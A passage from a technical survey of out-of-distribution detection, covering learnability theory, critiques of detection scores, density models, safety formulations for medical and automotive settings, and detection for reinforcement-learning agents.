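The bound is uninformative if d is large, since subtracting 2d could bring it to zero or below. Zhang and colleagues argue that d is limited in practice because new classes are so varied that some will look much like known ones. The bound also concerns cross-entropy, which can be high even when the classifier is right. A digit classifier that gives the correct digit 11% and each of the others about 9.9% has a loss of 2.2, almost as high as for an even spread, but still picks the right digit. The evidence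 that accuracy falls comes from the experiments.

Their remedy, Decoupled Uncertainty Learning, separates a network's kinds of uncertainty so that the uncertainty that signals a new class can rise without making the network unsure about a known object in bad weather. Zhang and colleagues report that it detected new classes better than earlier methods without reducing accuracy on shifted images, so they don't regard the trade-off as inevitable.

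The trade-off also doesn't apply to every detector. Computing a score from a finished network's outputs doesn't change its predictions. Some methods alter a finished network's internal activations, but in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, these methods kept average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images about the same as the unmodified network's. The trade-off that Zhang and colleagues measured comes from changing how the network is trained, as outlier exposure does.

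Generalisation might interfere with detection. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that giving some CLIP-based methods more ID training images did not consistently improve their detection of OOD images. It hypothesises that fine-tuned CLIP generalises so strongly that it confidently assigns new objects to known classes.

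## Can a detector succeed without knowing what the unknown inputs look like?

Most detectors learn only from ID data. Nobody tells them what the unfamiliar inputs will be, although their success depends on it.

### Every detector has a blind spot

A detector with a fixed threshold has to accept most ID inputs, so there is always some set of inputs it accepts. If a new source produces only inputs from that set, the detector accepts all of them. For example, in the invented digit-reader scores, a threshold of 0.85 accepted the letter O. If every new input is an O like that one, the detector flags none of them.

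*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that for practically any score, there is an OOD distribution on which the detector does no better than guessing at every threshold. One can construct such a distribution from the ID distribution by grouping inputs that have the same score, then shifting probability between inputs within each group while keeping the group's total the same. The resulting distribution of scores is identical to that of the ID data, so the AUROC is 50%. The proof applies even to scores computed from a perfect model of the ID data.

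For example, suppose the ID data consist of ten images, each with probability 1/10, and the score is that probability. If a source sends only the first image, every input scores 1/10, just as the ID data do.

Few people need to detect a source like that. The proof rules out a detector that works for all unknown inputs, but not one that works for those that actually occur. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath conclude that researchers must specify which OOD distributions matter.

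*GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) instead defines the detector's task as finding the support of the ID distribution, meaning all inputs with positive density, and rejecting everything else. The right answer for each input then doesn't depend on the OOD source. But if the ID data follow N(0,1), every number has positive density, so the ideal detector would accept even 50.

### When is detection learnable?

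In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) study which assumptions about the unknown make detection possible. In their setup, an algorithm receives n labelled ID examples and must produce a classifier that can also label inputs as "unknown". They call detection learnable for a collection of ID and OOD distribution pairs if, as n grows, the expected error approaches the lowest error that the chosen type of model allows. The rate of improvement must hold for every pair in the collection.

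If the collection contains all possible pairs, detection isn't learnable by any model that can both accept and reject. One obstacle is overlap, where the same input could come from either distribution. Suppose 10% of digits are zeros drawn as plain rings, and every unknown input is a letter O drawn the same way. Let α be the share of all inputs that are unknown. Accepting rings misclassifies a share α of all inputs, while rejecting them misclassifies 0.1(1 − α). Rejecting is better if α exceeds 1/11, or about 9%, but α can't be estimated from training digits, however many there are.

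Fang and colleagues prove that even when unknown inputs never overlap with known ones, fully connected networks and detectors that threshold the softmax or energy score can learn to detect every unknown input only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A large enough network can then succeed. Digital images meet this condition, but the result is of little practical help. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with 256 brightness levels each, which allows about 10^1,888 different images, and with one known class the model must be able to represent almost every way of dividing them into known and unknown.

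Narrower assumptions give more useful results. Suppose there are finitely many possible ID distributions and the inputs are bounded. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each ID distribution, a single model can do nearly as well as possible on both the ID data and every unknown that might accompany them. For the digit reader, the same network would have to read digits and reject letters, clothing and beaches. Detection can also be learnable for far-OOD inputs, which are separated from ID inputs by a minimum distance. Near-OOD inputs may overlap with ID ones, and Fang and colleagues leave the theory of detecting them as an open question.

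Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach less pessimistic conclusions by distinguishing two kinds of learnability. A collection of distributions is uniformly learnable if some fixed number of examples is enough for every distribution in it. It is non-uniformly learnable if an algorithm always finishes with a good detector, but the number of examples it needs depends on the distribution.

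Suppose the inputs are points on a line, and every unknown point is more than 1 away from every ID point. A detector that accepts everything within 1 of a training example never accepts an unknown. If all ID points lie within an interval of length 10, ten pieces of length 1 cover them, and one can calculate in advance how many examples are enough to reach all but the rarest pieces. If the ID points could form any number of scattered clusters, no fixed sample size is always enough. The algorithm can still keep collecting examples until nearly all new ones fall in the area it already accepts.

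The table gives the main results. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| ID and OOD inputs don't overlap | no | no |
| a gap of known minimum size separates them | yes | only with further limits, such as a known maximum size for the ID region |
| no overlap, and the ID or OOD density changes smoothly | yes | only with further limits, such as a known maximum size for the ID region |
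| no overlap, and the ID region is convex | no, in two or more dimensions | no, in two or more dimensions |
| no overlap, a convex ID region and an ID distribution with a density | yes | no, in two or more dimensions |

To see why the first row holds, suppose the ID data cover every number from 0 to 1 except one, and the unknown source always produces that missing number. A perfect detector exists, but no finite sample of ID numbers reveals which number it should reject. Garov and Chaudhuri use such rules, which accept everything except one number, to disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. The conjecture was that a perfect detector can be learned whenever its type of rule is learnable in ordinary classification.

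They suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data satisfy conditions like those in the table. That is plausible, but every "yes" depends on unknown inputs staying out of the ID region, and the second row also requires knowing the size of the gap. ID data alone can't confirm that unknown inputs stay out or how large the gap is.

### Far away, unsure or from somewhere else?

These proofs allow for bizarre unknowns, but detectors can also fail on ordinary ones, such as dogs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, by Yucen Lily Li and colleagues, argues that the usual scores don't measure whether an input came from a different distribution. A feature-based score, such as the Mahalanobis score, measures how far an input's features are from those of the training images. An uncertainty-based score, such as the top softmax probability, measures how unsure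 the classifier is about which known label applies.

To demonstrate this, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. Separating cats from airplanes and trucks doesn't require any feature that separates cats from dogs, and the two animals' features overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. A smaller network trained on automobiles and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it did real trucks.

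A classifier with only three classes needs few features, so the researchers also tested networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. For each network, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learned from the features of both ID and OOD images. They then tested it on unseen images. On difficult datasets such as ImageNet-OOD, even the oracle confused many ID and OOD images. The researchers conclude that no feature-based method can avoid these errors. That claim is too strong, because a more flexible classifier, or one that also used earlier layers, might find differences that a linear classifier misses in the last layer.

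Even if the features contain the necessary information, without OOD examples we don't know which features matter. Li and colleagues used OOD data to choose how many principal components, the directions in which the features vary most, the Mahalanobis score should use. This raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average. But the best directions depended on the type of OOD input. For one vision transformer, using the 32 directions that improved detection on ImageNet-OOD worsened it on textures and nature photographs.

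Uncertainty-based scores fail in two other ways. First, ID images can be ambiguous. If a photograph shows a keyboard and a mouse, a classifier that recognises both may give each a probability of 50%. Uncertainty-based scores distinguished ImageNet photographs for which people had listed several valid labels from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%. Second, a classifier can be confident about a new class. All the scores did about as badly as guessing on pictures of striped patterns.

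Across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, the softmax score had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, and the largest logit, energy and entropy each averaged over 60%. These detectors therefore accept most OOD images, although they are better than guessing, which would have an FPR95 of 95%.

One test on text used BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the FPR95 threshold, the detectors accepted 95.0% to 95.7% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, and 82.6% to 88.4% of pairs from QNLI, which comes from questions about Wikipedia. SNLI uses the same three labels as BART's training data, so its pairs are covariate-shifted ID. Many users would want the model to accept them, so the high SNLI acceptance rate is not necessarily a failure.

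### What do the proposed remedies cost?

Outlier exposure minimises

E_ID[CE(f(x), y)] + α · E_out[CE(f(x′), u)],

where CE is the cross-entropy loss, f(x) is the network's prediction, y is the correct label and u gives every known class the same probability. The first term rewards correct answers on ID images, and the second rewards uncertainty on the outliers x′. A larger α gives the second term more weight.

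Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 normally and another with outlier exposure, with α set to 0.5. The second network was better at detecting new classes, but not MNIST digits, which look very different from the photographs it had used as outliers. It also classified ordinary CIFAR-10 images less accurately, and its accuracy on known classes under covariate shift fell by over 10%. The tests included photographs from other collections and images with noise, blur or fog. The experiment used only one type of network and one set of outliers, so the loss of accuracy may differ with others.

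Another remedy is to add an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups. It failed to reject hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups or skyscrapers.

Ensembles and Bayesian methods measure epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which model is right given limited data. It is high when models that fit the training data disagree about an input. With more ID data, however, the models come to agree, even though OOD inputs are as common as before. In an experiment with three known classes, detection got worse as the training set grew, until it was about as bad as with a single model.

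Combining a feature-based score with an uncertainty-based one helped detect textures for some networks, but didn't consistently help with other unknowns. If a network produces the same features for two images, it also produces the same logits, so adding the scores can't distinguish the images.

### Density models and the missing half of the ratio

A generative model learns the density p(x) of ID data directly, so its features don't depend on which classes it must separate. Li and colleagues argue that such a model still can't solve the problem, because we can know how common x is among ID data without knowing how common it is elsewhere.

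Their example has ID data from N(0,1) and OOD data from N(2,1). The model is N(μ,1), and the detector uses its density as the score. With μ = 0, the model matches the ID distribution exactly, and the AUROC is about 85.5%. With μ = −1, the model fits the ID data badly, but the AUROC rises to 91.9%. As μ moves towards minus infinity, the AUROC approaches its maximum of 92.1%. The best detector scores smaller values as more familiar, because OOD values tend to be larger.

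That detector is designed for a shift in a known direction. If the OOD data came from N(−2,1) instead, the detector's AUROC would fall to 7.9%, while the true density would still score 85.5%. So the true density is a sensible choice when the direction of the shift is unknown, even though it isn't the best for either direction.

*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* recommends the likelihood ratio, p_in(x)/p_out(x), which divides the ID density by the OOD density. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that a test based on this ratio misses the fewest OOD inputs of any test with the same false-alarm rate. The ratio therefore also gives the highest possible AUROC. If ID inputs follow N(0,1) and OOD inputs follow N(2,1), the ratio is exp(2 − 2x), which falls as x rises, so the best ranking treats larger numbers as more likely to be OOD.

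If we assume that p_out is constant, the ratio ranks inputs by p_in alone. Ranking by density therefore amounts to assuming that unknown inputs are spread evenly. But whether they are spread evenly depends on how we describe the data, a problem that *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* analyses. Suppose the ID data are squares whose sides vary evenly between 0 and 1 metre. If we describe the squares by side, they all have a density of 1. If we describe them by area a, the density is 1/(2√a), which is 5 for a square with a 10-centimetre side and 0.5 for one with a 1-metre side. A density detector would now rate the small square as ten times as familiar as the large one, although the squares haven't changed. A likelihood ratio avoids this because changing the description multiplies both densities by the same factor.

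Nobody knows p_out, so researchers use a substitute, such as a model of general photographs or the size of the compressed image file. The likelihood ratio is the best score only if the substitute resembles the real p_out. Using file size assumes that simple images are more likely to be unknown. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) found that correcting for file size raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 10.5% to 78.2% when the ID data was CIFAR-10, but lowered it from 17.9% to 7.7% when the ID data was celebrity faces.

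Overlap may also matter less for images than for bell curves. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath point out that the distribution behind CIFAR-10 would never produce a house number. A perfect model would therefore give house numbers zero density, and detection would succeed. They attribute current failures to estimation error. This contradicts Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation that house numbers may lie in a high-density region that contains almost no samples.

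No one has a perfect model, so current evidence doesn't settle the dispute, but better models have not reliably improved detection. When Li and colleagues trained generative models of different sizes on faces, the models that described faces better were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet often reconstructed textures it had never seen accurately, and it failed badly at detecting them.

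Bomatter and colleagues keep the generative model but replace the density score with a statistical test. Their model converts each image into 3,072 numbers that should behave like independent draws from N(0,1) if the image is ID. The method treats each image's numbers as a sample and tests whether they follow that distribution and whether they are correlated. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, its AUROC was 94.6% against house numbers but only 67.1% against faces.

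The method can also guarantee a chosen false-alarm rate using only ID data, but it cannot guarantee the rate of missed unknowns, which depends on what the unknowns are. The same is true of any detector with a threshold set to accept 95% of ID inputs.

### How far does the critique reach?

Later studies partly support Li and colleagues. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) compared detectors fitted only to ID data with a linear classifier that also learned from OOD examples. The inputs were measurements of how a network's internal representation changes when parts of the network are switched off. In 19 settings, the classifier's AUROC was 87% to 100%, and no ID-only detector matched it. When the unknown class was a newsgroup about Mac hardware, the ID-only detectors scored 51% to 60% and the classifier scored 88.2%.

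But the gap isn't always large. On scanned documents, the ID-only detectors scored between 82% and 94% on four unknown classes, and the classifier scored between 96% and 99%. An earlier test on one of those classes, memos, had given an AUROC of 32.6% because the network's training data and the detector's set of normal examples mistakenly included memos. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the network, the same detector scored 91.1%. Faulty tests may therefore account for some of the apparent evidence that detection is impossible.

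*MOOD* (2026) covers a very different field, predicting the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, every detector that had no OOD examples had a median AUROC within one point of the 50% expected from guessing. The best detector averaged 53.1%. Classifiers trained on labelled examples averaged only about 54%, so the main difficulty in most settings was probably that the measurements contained little usable information about the shift, rather than the choice of features.

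The critique applies less to anomaly detection when the range of defects is narrow. A camera on a production line photographs the same kind of screw against the same background, and most defects change the screw's surface or outline. An engineer can choose features that respond to such changes, whereas a classifier trained to tell screws from bolts may ignore scratches. An "anything else" class works only if future defects resemble old ones, and here they may. These advantages disappear if a machine starts producing a new kind of fault that the chosen features don't register, such as a thread with slightly the wrong spacing.

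The critique is also weaker if an anomaly is defined as an input with low density, as Ruff and colleagues define it. The user then wants to find low-density inputs, and *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* accepts low density as a reasonable basis for detecting outliers. The example of the squares still applies, however, so someone has to choose how to describe the data.

Testing a whole dataset avoids part of the problem because the dataset contains examples of the unknown inputs. Rabanser and colleagues trained a domain classifier to tell old images from new ones. It works much like the oracle, and such a classifier can estimate the likelihood ratio. The proof by Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath concerns single inputs, and it applies even to scores that would reveal any difference given enough data. For example, if a source keeps repeating one of ten ID images, a detector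 can't notice this from one image, but the repetition is obvious after twenty.

If a classifier confidently labels 100 dog images as trucks, a dataset test that uses only the classifier's outputs may still be unable to tell them from 100 images of real trucks.

The dog example applies less to large pretrained models. A network trained on millions of varied images probably has features that separate dogs from cats, even if the user's list contains only cats, airplanes and trucks. Seleznova and colleagues compared pretrained networks with networks of similar design and accuracy trained only on the ID data. Detectors that measure how far features depart from the ID pattern tended to do best with pretrained networks, while detectors that rely on low confidence or unusual activations often did better with networks trained only on ID data.

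Pretraining doesn't identify which features will matter for the next unknown input. Li and colleagues tested DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data, on ImageNet-OOD. The oracle's AUROC was still more than five points below perfect, and the best of six ordinary detectors did considerably worse. In a wider comparison of 54 networks, detection of ImageNet-OOD images improved sharply for the best-performing networks, but these had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the collection from which the supposedly unknown images came.

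## Which safety question does each formulation answer?

No detector works for every unknown input, so whoever deploys one has to decide what it should find and what should happen after an alarm. The table matches each formulation with the question it can answer.

| Formulation | Safety question | Response to an alarm | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory anomaly detection | Does this input show damage or unfamiliar recording conditions? | stop, check the equipment and record the input again | new classes that look normal on the surface |
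| Novelty detection | Does this input belong to none of the known classes? | have a person study and label it, then perhaps extend the model | mistakes on known classes |
| Open-set or OOD detection | Is the right answer missing from the classifier's list? | withhold the answer and defer to a person | mistakes on known classes, and changes in how often those classes occur |
| Outlier detection | Which items in this collection don't fit the rest? | check them, then relabel or remove them before training | errors that most of the collection shares |
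| Dataset-level test | Have the inputs as a whole changed since training? | find the cause, measure accuracy again and retrain if necessary | a single strange input, and new meanings for unchanged inputs |
| Failure detection | Is the model likely to be wrong about this input? | defer this input to a person | the cause of the mistake, and unapproved inputs that the model happens to get right |

Novelty detection and open-set recognition should flag the same inputs but differ here mainly in how the system responds. A planetary rover might examine an unfamiliar rock more closely, whereas a diagnostic system should withhold its answer. Hodge and colleagues also stress that the response should depend on the type of alarm. A system might alert an operator or switch to a safer mode with reduced performance, while a lasting change may require retraining both the model and its detector.

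### A chest X-ray classifier

Suppose a hospital's classifier labels every chest X-ray "healthy", "pneumonia" or "collapsed lung", and four things happen in one year. Some pixels fail in one machine's image sensor and leave a bright stripe across its X-rays. A patient arrives with tuberculosis, which isn't one of the labels. The hospital buys a new scanner that makes slightly darker images. In winter, the share of patients with pneumonia rises from 1% to 5%. An ideal system of each type would respond as follows.

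| Formulation | Faulty plate | Tuberculosis | New scanner | More pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory anomaly detection | alarm | no alarm | alarm if one image is enough to show the change | no alarm |
| Novelty, open-set or OOD detection | no alarm | alarm | no alarm | no alarm |
| Outlier detection on stored images | alarm if few images have the stripe | alarm if few patients have it | alarm only while such images are rare | no alarm |
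| Dataset-level test | alarm after enough striped images | no alarm for one patient | alarm | alarm |
| Failure detection | alarm if the stripe causes a mistake | alarm | alarm on images the classifier misreads | alarm on images the classifier misreads |

The stripe is fairly easy to find because chest X-rays from a few machines look very similar. The right response is to repeat the X-ray and repair the plate. If the staff mistook the stripe for a lasting shift and retrained on striped images, they would adapt the classifier to a broken machine.

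Tuberculosis is harder to detect because it can look much like pneumonia on an X-ray. None of the classifier's existing classes is correct, so a radiologist has to read the image. If more patients with tuberculosis arrive, the hospital can collect their X-rays and add a tuberculosis class.

Only a dataset-level test is likely to detect the new scanner's slightly darker images, and the hospital would then need confirmed diagnoses for some of them to check whether the classifier has become less accurate. If the image file records which machine took the X-ray, a much simpler option is a rule that flags the new scanner on its first day, before a statistical test has enough images.

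The winter outbreak changes how likely a flagged patient is to have pneumonia, even though it doesn't make any image unusual. In the earlier pneumonia example, the classifier flags 80% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it. At those rates, about 7% of flagged patients have pneumonia when 1% of all patients do, and about 30% when 5% do. The hospital should therefore update the probabilities it reports, and rejecting images would not help.

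When the hospital assembles the year's images for retraining, outlier detection can pick out the striped X-rays, unless the faulty machine took most of the images.

Running several of these systems together can narrow down the cause of an alarm. Many single-image alarms from one room suggest faulty equipment. If only the dataset-level test raises an alarm, the hospital can compare X-rays of patients with the same confirmed diagnosis before and after the change. A new scanner would change how those images look, but an outbreak alone would not.

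### How many alarms are real?

Suppose the hospital's open-set detector has an FPR95 of 20%, and 10 of the next 10,000 X-rays show a disease that isn't on the list. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the detector accepts 20% of the new ones, so on average it catches 8 of the 10. It also rejects 5% of the 9,990 familiar images, which is about 500. Only about 8 of the 508 alarms, or 1.6%, are for X-rays that show an unlisted disease.

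On a benchmark with 10,000 familiar and 10,000 new images, however, the same detector would raise 8,000 correct alarms and 500 false ones, so 94% of its alarms would be real. Its AUROC and FPR95 would be the same in both cases.

Whether 500 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after each alarm. If a radiologist reads every X-ray anyway, an alarm may only change the reading order. If each alarm takes an extra five minutes, 508 of them take about 42 hours, or more than five hours for every new disease found. Some of that time would still be useful, because images that the classifier misclassifies also tend to have low scores. The same threshold would be unworkable for a car that stopped at every alarm, because at ten images a second, a false-alarm rate of 5% means 1,800 false alarms an hour.

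If the detector catches eight new cases, it can wrongly reject only eight of the 9,990 familiar images, or 0.08%, for half of the hospital's alarms to be real. FPR95 describes a single threshold, so it doesn't show whether the detector can do this.

Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers set measurable requirements, such as a maximum false-positive rate at a stated detection rate, instead of just asking for a robust detector. To work out how many alarms such a requirement implies, the hospital also needs to estimate how common new diseases are among its patients, and it may have little to base that estimate on.

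### Leaving the design conditions

A hospital that approves its classifier only for certain scanners sets a limit that doesn't depend on how the images look. Safety engineers set similar limits for autonomous systems. They call the conditions under which a system is supposed to operate its operational design domain (usually abbreviated ODD, which is easy to confuse with OOD). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary of draft United Nations rules by the law firm Sidley, lists what a manufacturer must describe for an automated driving system, including geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users.

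An input can leave the design domain without leaving the training distribution, and vice versa. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign recognition system meant for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside its design domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may have too few training images for the system to learn. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* gives the example of kangaroos, which are missing from driving datasets that consist mostly of common urban objects. For a car approved for rural Australia, a kangaroo would be well within the design domain. The table adds the opposite case, an ordinary street just outside the area where the car is permitted to drive.

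| | Familiar from training | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the design domain | a common European sign | a rare European sign, or a kangaroo in Australia |
| Outside the design domain | an ordinary street beyond the permitted area | a Chinese sign |

A detector that works from camera images can't be expected to flag the ordinary street, because nothing about it looks strange. A satellite positioning receiver and a map can flag it easily, but they don't help with the kangaroo.

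Hodge and colleagues describe a further gap, in which the training data include a sign but the model fails to learn it because of how the developers configured the training. This is a case for failure detection, since the sign is in both the design domain and the data. Hodge and colleagues still call such gaps OOD with respect to the model, so they use the term much more broadly than for the appearance of new classes.

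Dario and colleagues tested three runway monitors, which together caught more than twice as many mistakes as any one did alone. The monitors therefore mostly caught different mistakes, which supports using separate checks.

Hodge and colleagues also warn against equating "OOD" with "unsafe", as they find some researchers do. A system can handle an unfamiliar situation safely, and some shifts are beneficial, such as new medical data that include more patients from a minority group. But the evidence that a system is safe no longer applies outside its design domain. That evidence is usually in a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough under stated conditions. A high score for the detector can't replace this argument, because a component that is right 99% of the time may still cause serious accidents in the remaining 1%.

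### What aviation and road rules require

Recent rules for automated driving also rely on safety cases. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving systems in June 2026. Manufacturers must show that their system drives at least as well as a competent human and keep monitoring its performance on the road. According to the session notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules depend more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass-fail tests. A detector's benchmark score can therefore be at most one piece of evidence in the safety case.

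The forum approved two texts, but one of them, the draft regulation on approving vehicles, has not yet been formally adopted. According to a United Nations notice (2026), it will count as adopted unless countries object within six months. The depositary received the draft on 28 July 2026, so this period runs until at least late January 2027.

The rules also differ in who must notice a problem. According to a text on driver-assistance systems on EUR-Lex, an automated driving system has to manage every situation reasonably expected in its design domain without the driver's help. An assistance system may fail to recognise certain environmental conditions, so the driver must stay in control throughout and, in effect, detect the conditions the system misses.

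China's new national standard covers Level 3 vehicles, which drive themselves but may ask a person to take over, and the more independent Level 4 vehicles. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, if the person in a Level 3 vehicle fails to take over, the vehicle must carry out a "minimum risk maneuver" to reach a safer condition. A moving car that defers to a person therefore also needs a safe alternative in case that person doesn't respond.

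The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects applicants to show that their description of a learned component's design domain is complete (Stefani et al., 2026). This requirement is hard to meet because just six conditions, such as altitude, viewing angle and brightness, give a million combinations if each has ten levels. Even a dataset with examples of every combination could lack an unusual pattern of snow on a runway, because two images with the same combination can still look very different.

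*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) finds that EASA's framework offers only limited guidance on translating assumptions about the whole system into requirements for the learned component. For example, "operates in light rain" is a condition for an aircraft, but a neural network receives images with lower contrast and drops on the lens. Someone has to decide which images represent light rain before anyone can test whether the training data cover it.

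EASA is still developing its rules. The Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) announced that EASA had opened detailed specifications on trustworthy AI for comment on 10 November 2025. An earlier technical report, EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II*, treated OOD inputs as part of safety assessment and discussed monitoring for a system that detects other air traffic visually.

### When there are no classes

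A robot or game-playing agent often learns by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, receives rewards, and learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state. There is no list of classes, so an input can't belong to a class missing from the list, and the usual definition of semantic shift doesn't apply.

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) adapts the taxonomy of Yang and colleagues. It defines a sensory anomaly as a change in what the agent observes, such as a smudge on a camera lens, and a semantic anomaly as a change in how the environment responds to actions, such as a change in gravity. A semantic anomaly changes P(S'|S,A), the probability of the next state S' given the current state S and the action A.

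This kind of semantic anomaly is more like concept shift than a new class, because the state and the action can both be familiar and only the outcome is different. Similarly, a seven without a crossbar looked the same after the post office changed its meaning. "Observation change" and "dynamics change" are clearer names for the two kinds.

An agent's observations may not be enough to distinguish a sensor fault from a change in the agent's dynamics. Suppose an agent observes only its speed, starts from rest and meets no friction. If its speedometer reads 20% too high, the same actions produce the same readings as they would with an accurate speedometer and an engine that produces 20% more force. The difference matters because the agent moves faster only with the stronger engine.

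Unlike an image classifier, an agent also influences its own future inputs. If one wheel of a robot sticks, the robot drifts into places it never visited in training, so a fault in its movements changes what it observes.

### Experiments with a simulated lander

Many detectors for agents predict what will happen next and measure how far off the prediction was. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) used this principle in an early benchmark and measured detection time as well as accuracy.

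*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in Lunar Lander, a simple game in which an agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. The agent observes eight numbers, including the spacecraft's position, speed and tilt. The researchers fitted the detectors to 30 normal runs, then tested them on 20 runs with each fault. A run could last up to 500 steps, and the fault began after about a third of that.

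Scores can change during a normal run because landing looks different from flying. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge, separated early steps from late ones with an AUROC of 81.2% when there was no fault. To control for this, Mittag and colleagues compared each step after the start of a fault with the same step of a normal run with the same random seed. This lowered that detector's average AUROC from 90.1% to 53.9%.

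For each of six faults, the table shows results for the detector with the highest AUROC. The third column gives the share of normal steps that detector flags when it catches 95% of faulty ones. Mittag and colleagues call this FPR95, but it reverses the definition used so far, which fixes the share of ID inputs accepted. If a detector raises no alarm, its delay is recorded as 334 steps, the longest possible.

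| Fault | AUROC | Normal steps flagged | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| noisy sensors | 99.9% | 0% | 0.1 |
| engine control sticks | 91.9% | 50.9% | 45.3 |
| every movement is larger | 92.7% | 17.0% | 297.3 |
| movements gradually become larger | 86.9% | 48.7% | 326.1 |
| observations arrive late | 69.7% | 84.6% | 322.8 |
| movements are larger only when the main engine fires | 63.6% | 87.6% | 334.0 |

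Noisy sensors are easy to detect because the readings themselves look wrong, but late observations are difficult because each one is a normal reading from a few steps earlier. Larger changes are also easier to detect. When movements were 15% larger than normal, the best detector for that fault had an AUROC of only 60.8%, and when they were 2.2 times as large, it was 92.7%.

A low AUROC in the last row doesn't necessarily mean that the detector missed the altered movements, because Mittag and colleagues count every step after the fault begins as faulty, even when the main engine is off and the movement is normal. If the main engine fired on 30% of the steps after the fault began, a detector that recognised every altered movement and nothing else would have an AUROC of about 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 65%.

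The long delays come from the choice of threshold. An ensemble of networks that predicts the next state had the highest AUROC in each of the last four rows, but its threshold was the highest score on a set of normal steps, so it rarely raised an alarm. A detector that used statistics of recent steps had a slightly lower AUROC for larger movements, 89.9%, but raised an alarm after 27 steps on average. Anyone who needs a quick response might prefer it.

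Short delays can also be misleading, because a false alarm after the fault begins counts as a detection. A detector that has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each normal step will go off after about 100 steps on average, even if nothing is wrong. Mittag and colleagues present their results as a demonstration of the benchmark with one game and one trained agent, so the ranking of the detectors may not hold for other games or agents.

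### Errors that persist over time

Nasvytis and colleagues criticise earlier tests for using mostly random noise that is independent from step to step, or constant changes such as different gravity. A smudge on a lens instead causes similar errors in one image after another. They imitate this with noise that depends on its previous value:

Yₜ = 0.95 × Yₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where Yₜ is the noise at step t and εₜ is a new random error. If the noise at one step is 2, its expected value at the next is 1.9, whereas independent noise would be expected to return to zero. A detector that judges each step separately can easily miss such a pattern.

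Leading detectors failed to identify these anomalies. Nasvytis and colleagues' method, DEXTER, calculates many statistics from a series of observations, including how strongly successive values are correlated. It then uses isolation forests, which split the data at random and treat points that are easy to separate from the rest as anomalies. DEXTER detected the anomalies reliably across the benchmarks, and a version that accumulates evidence with a CUSUM rule needed fewer steps to detect them.

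This test suits DEXTER well because correlation is one of the statistics it calculates. Nasvytis and colleagues chose a broad set of statistics to avoid targeting any one anomaly, but the result is still stronger evidence for judging a series of steps together than for DEXTER's general ability to detect faults.

### Asking for help too late

An agent can respond to an unfamiliar situation by asking for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right of the level during training, but could be anywhere in the test levels. The agent still ran to the right and often jumped over the coin.

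This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent acts competently on OOD inputs but pursues an unintended goal. In the training levels, "go right" and "reach the coin" call for the same behaviour, so nobody could tell from the agent's success which goal it had learned.

Trinh and colleagues let the agent ask a second agent, trained on the test levels, what to do. They first tried five measures of uncertainty about the next action, such as a low probability for the most likely action. Asking for help always improved the results. But the agent mostly asked when it reached the wall at the far right, after it had passed the coin, and it rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of the level.

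Its overall uncertainty hardly changed either. With the threshold set so that the agent would have asked on 20% of training steps, it asked on close to 20% of steps in the test levels. So even a dataset-level test on these uncertainties would have had little to detect.

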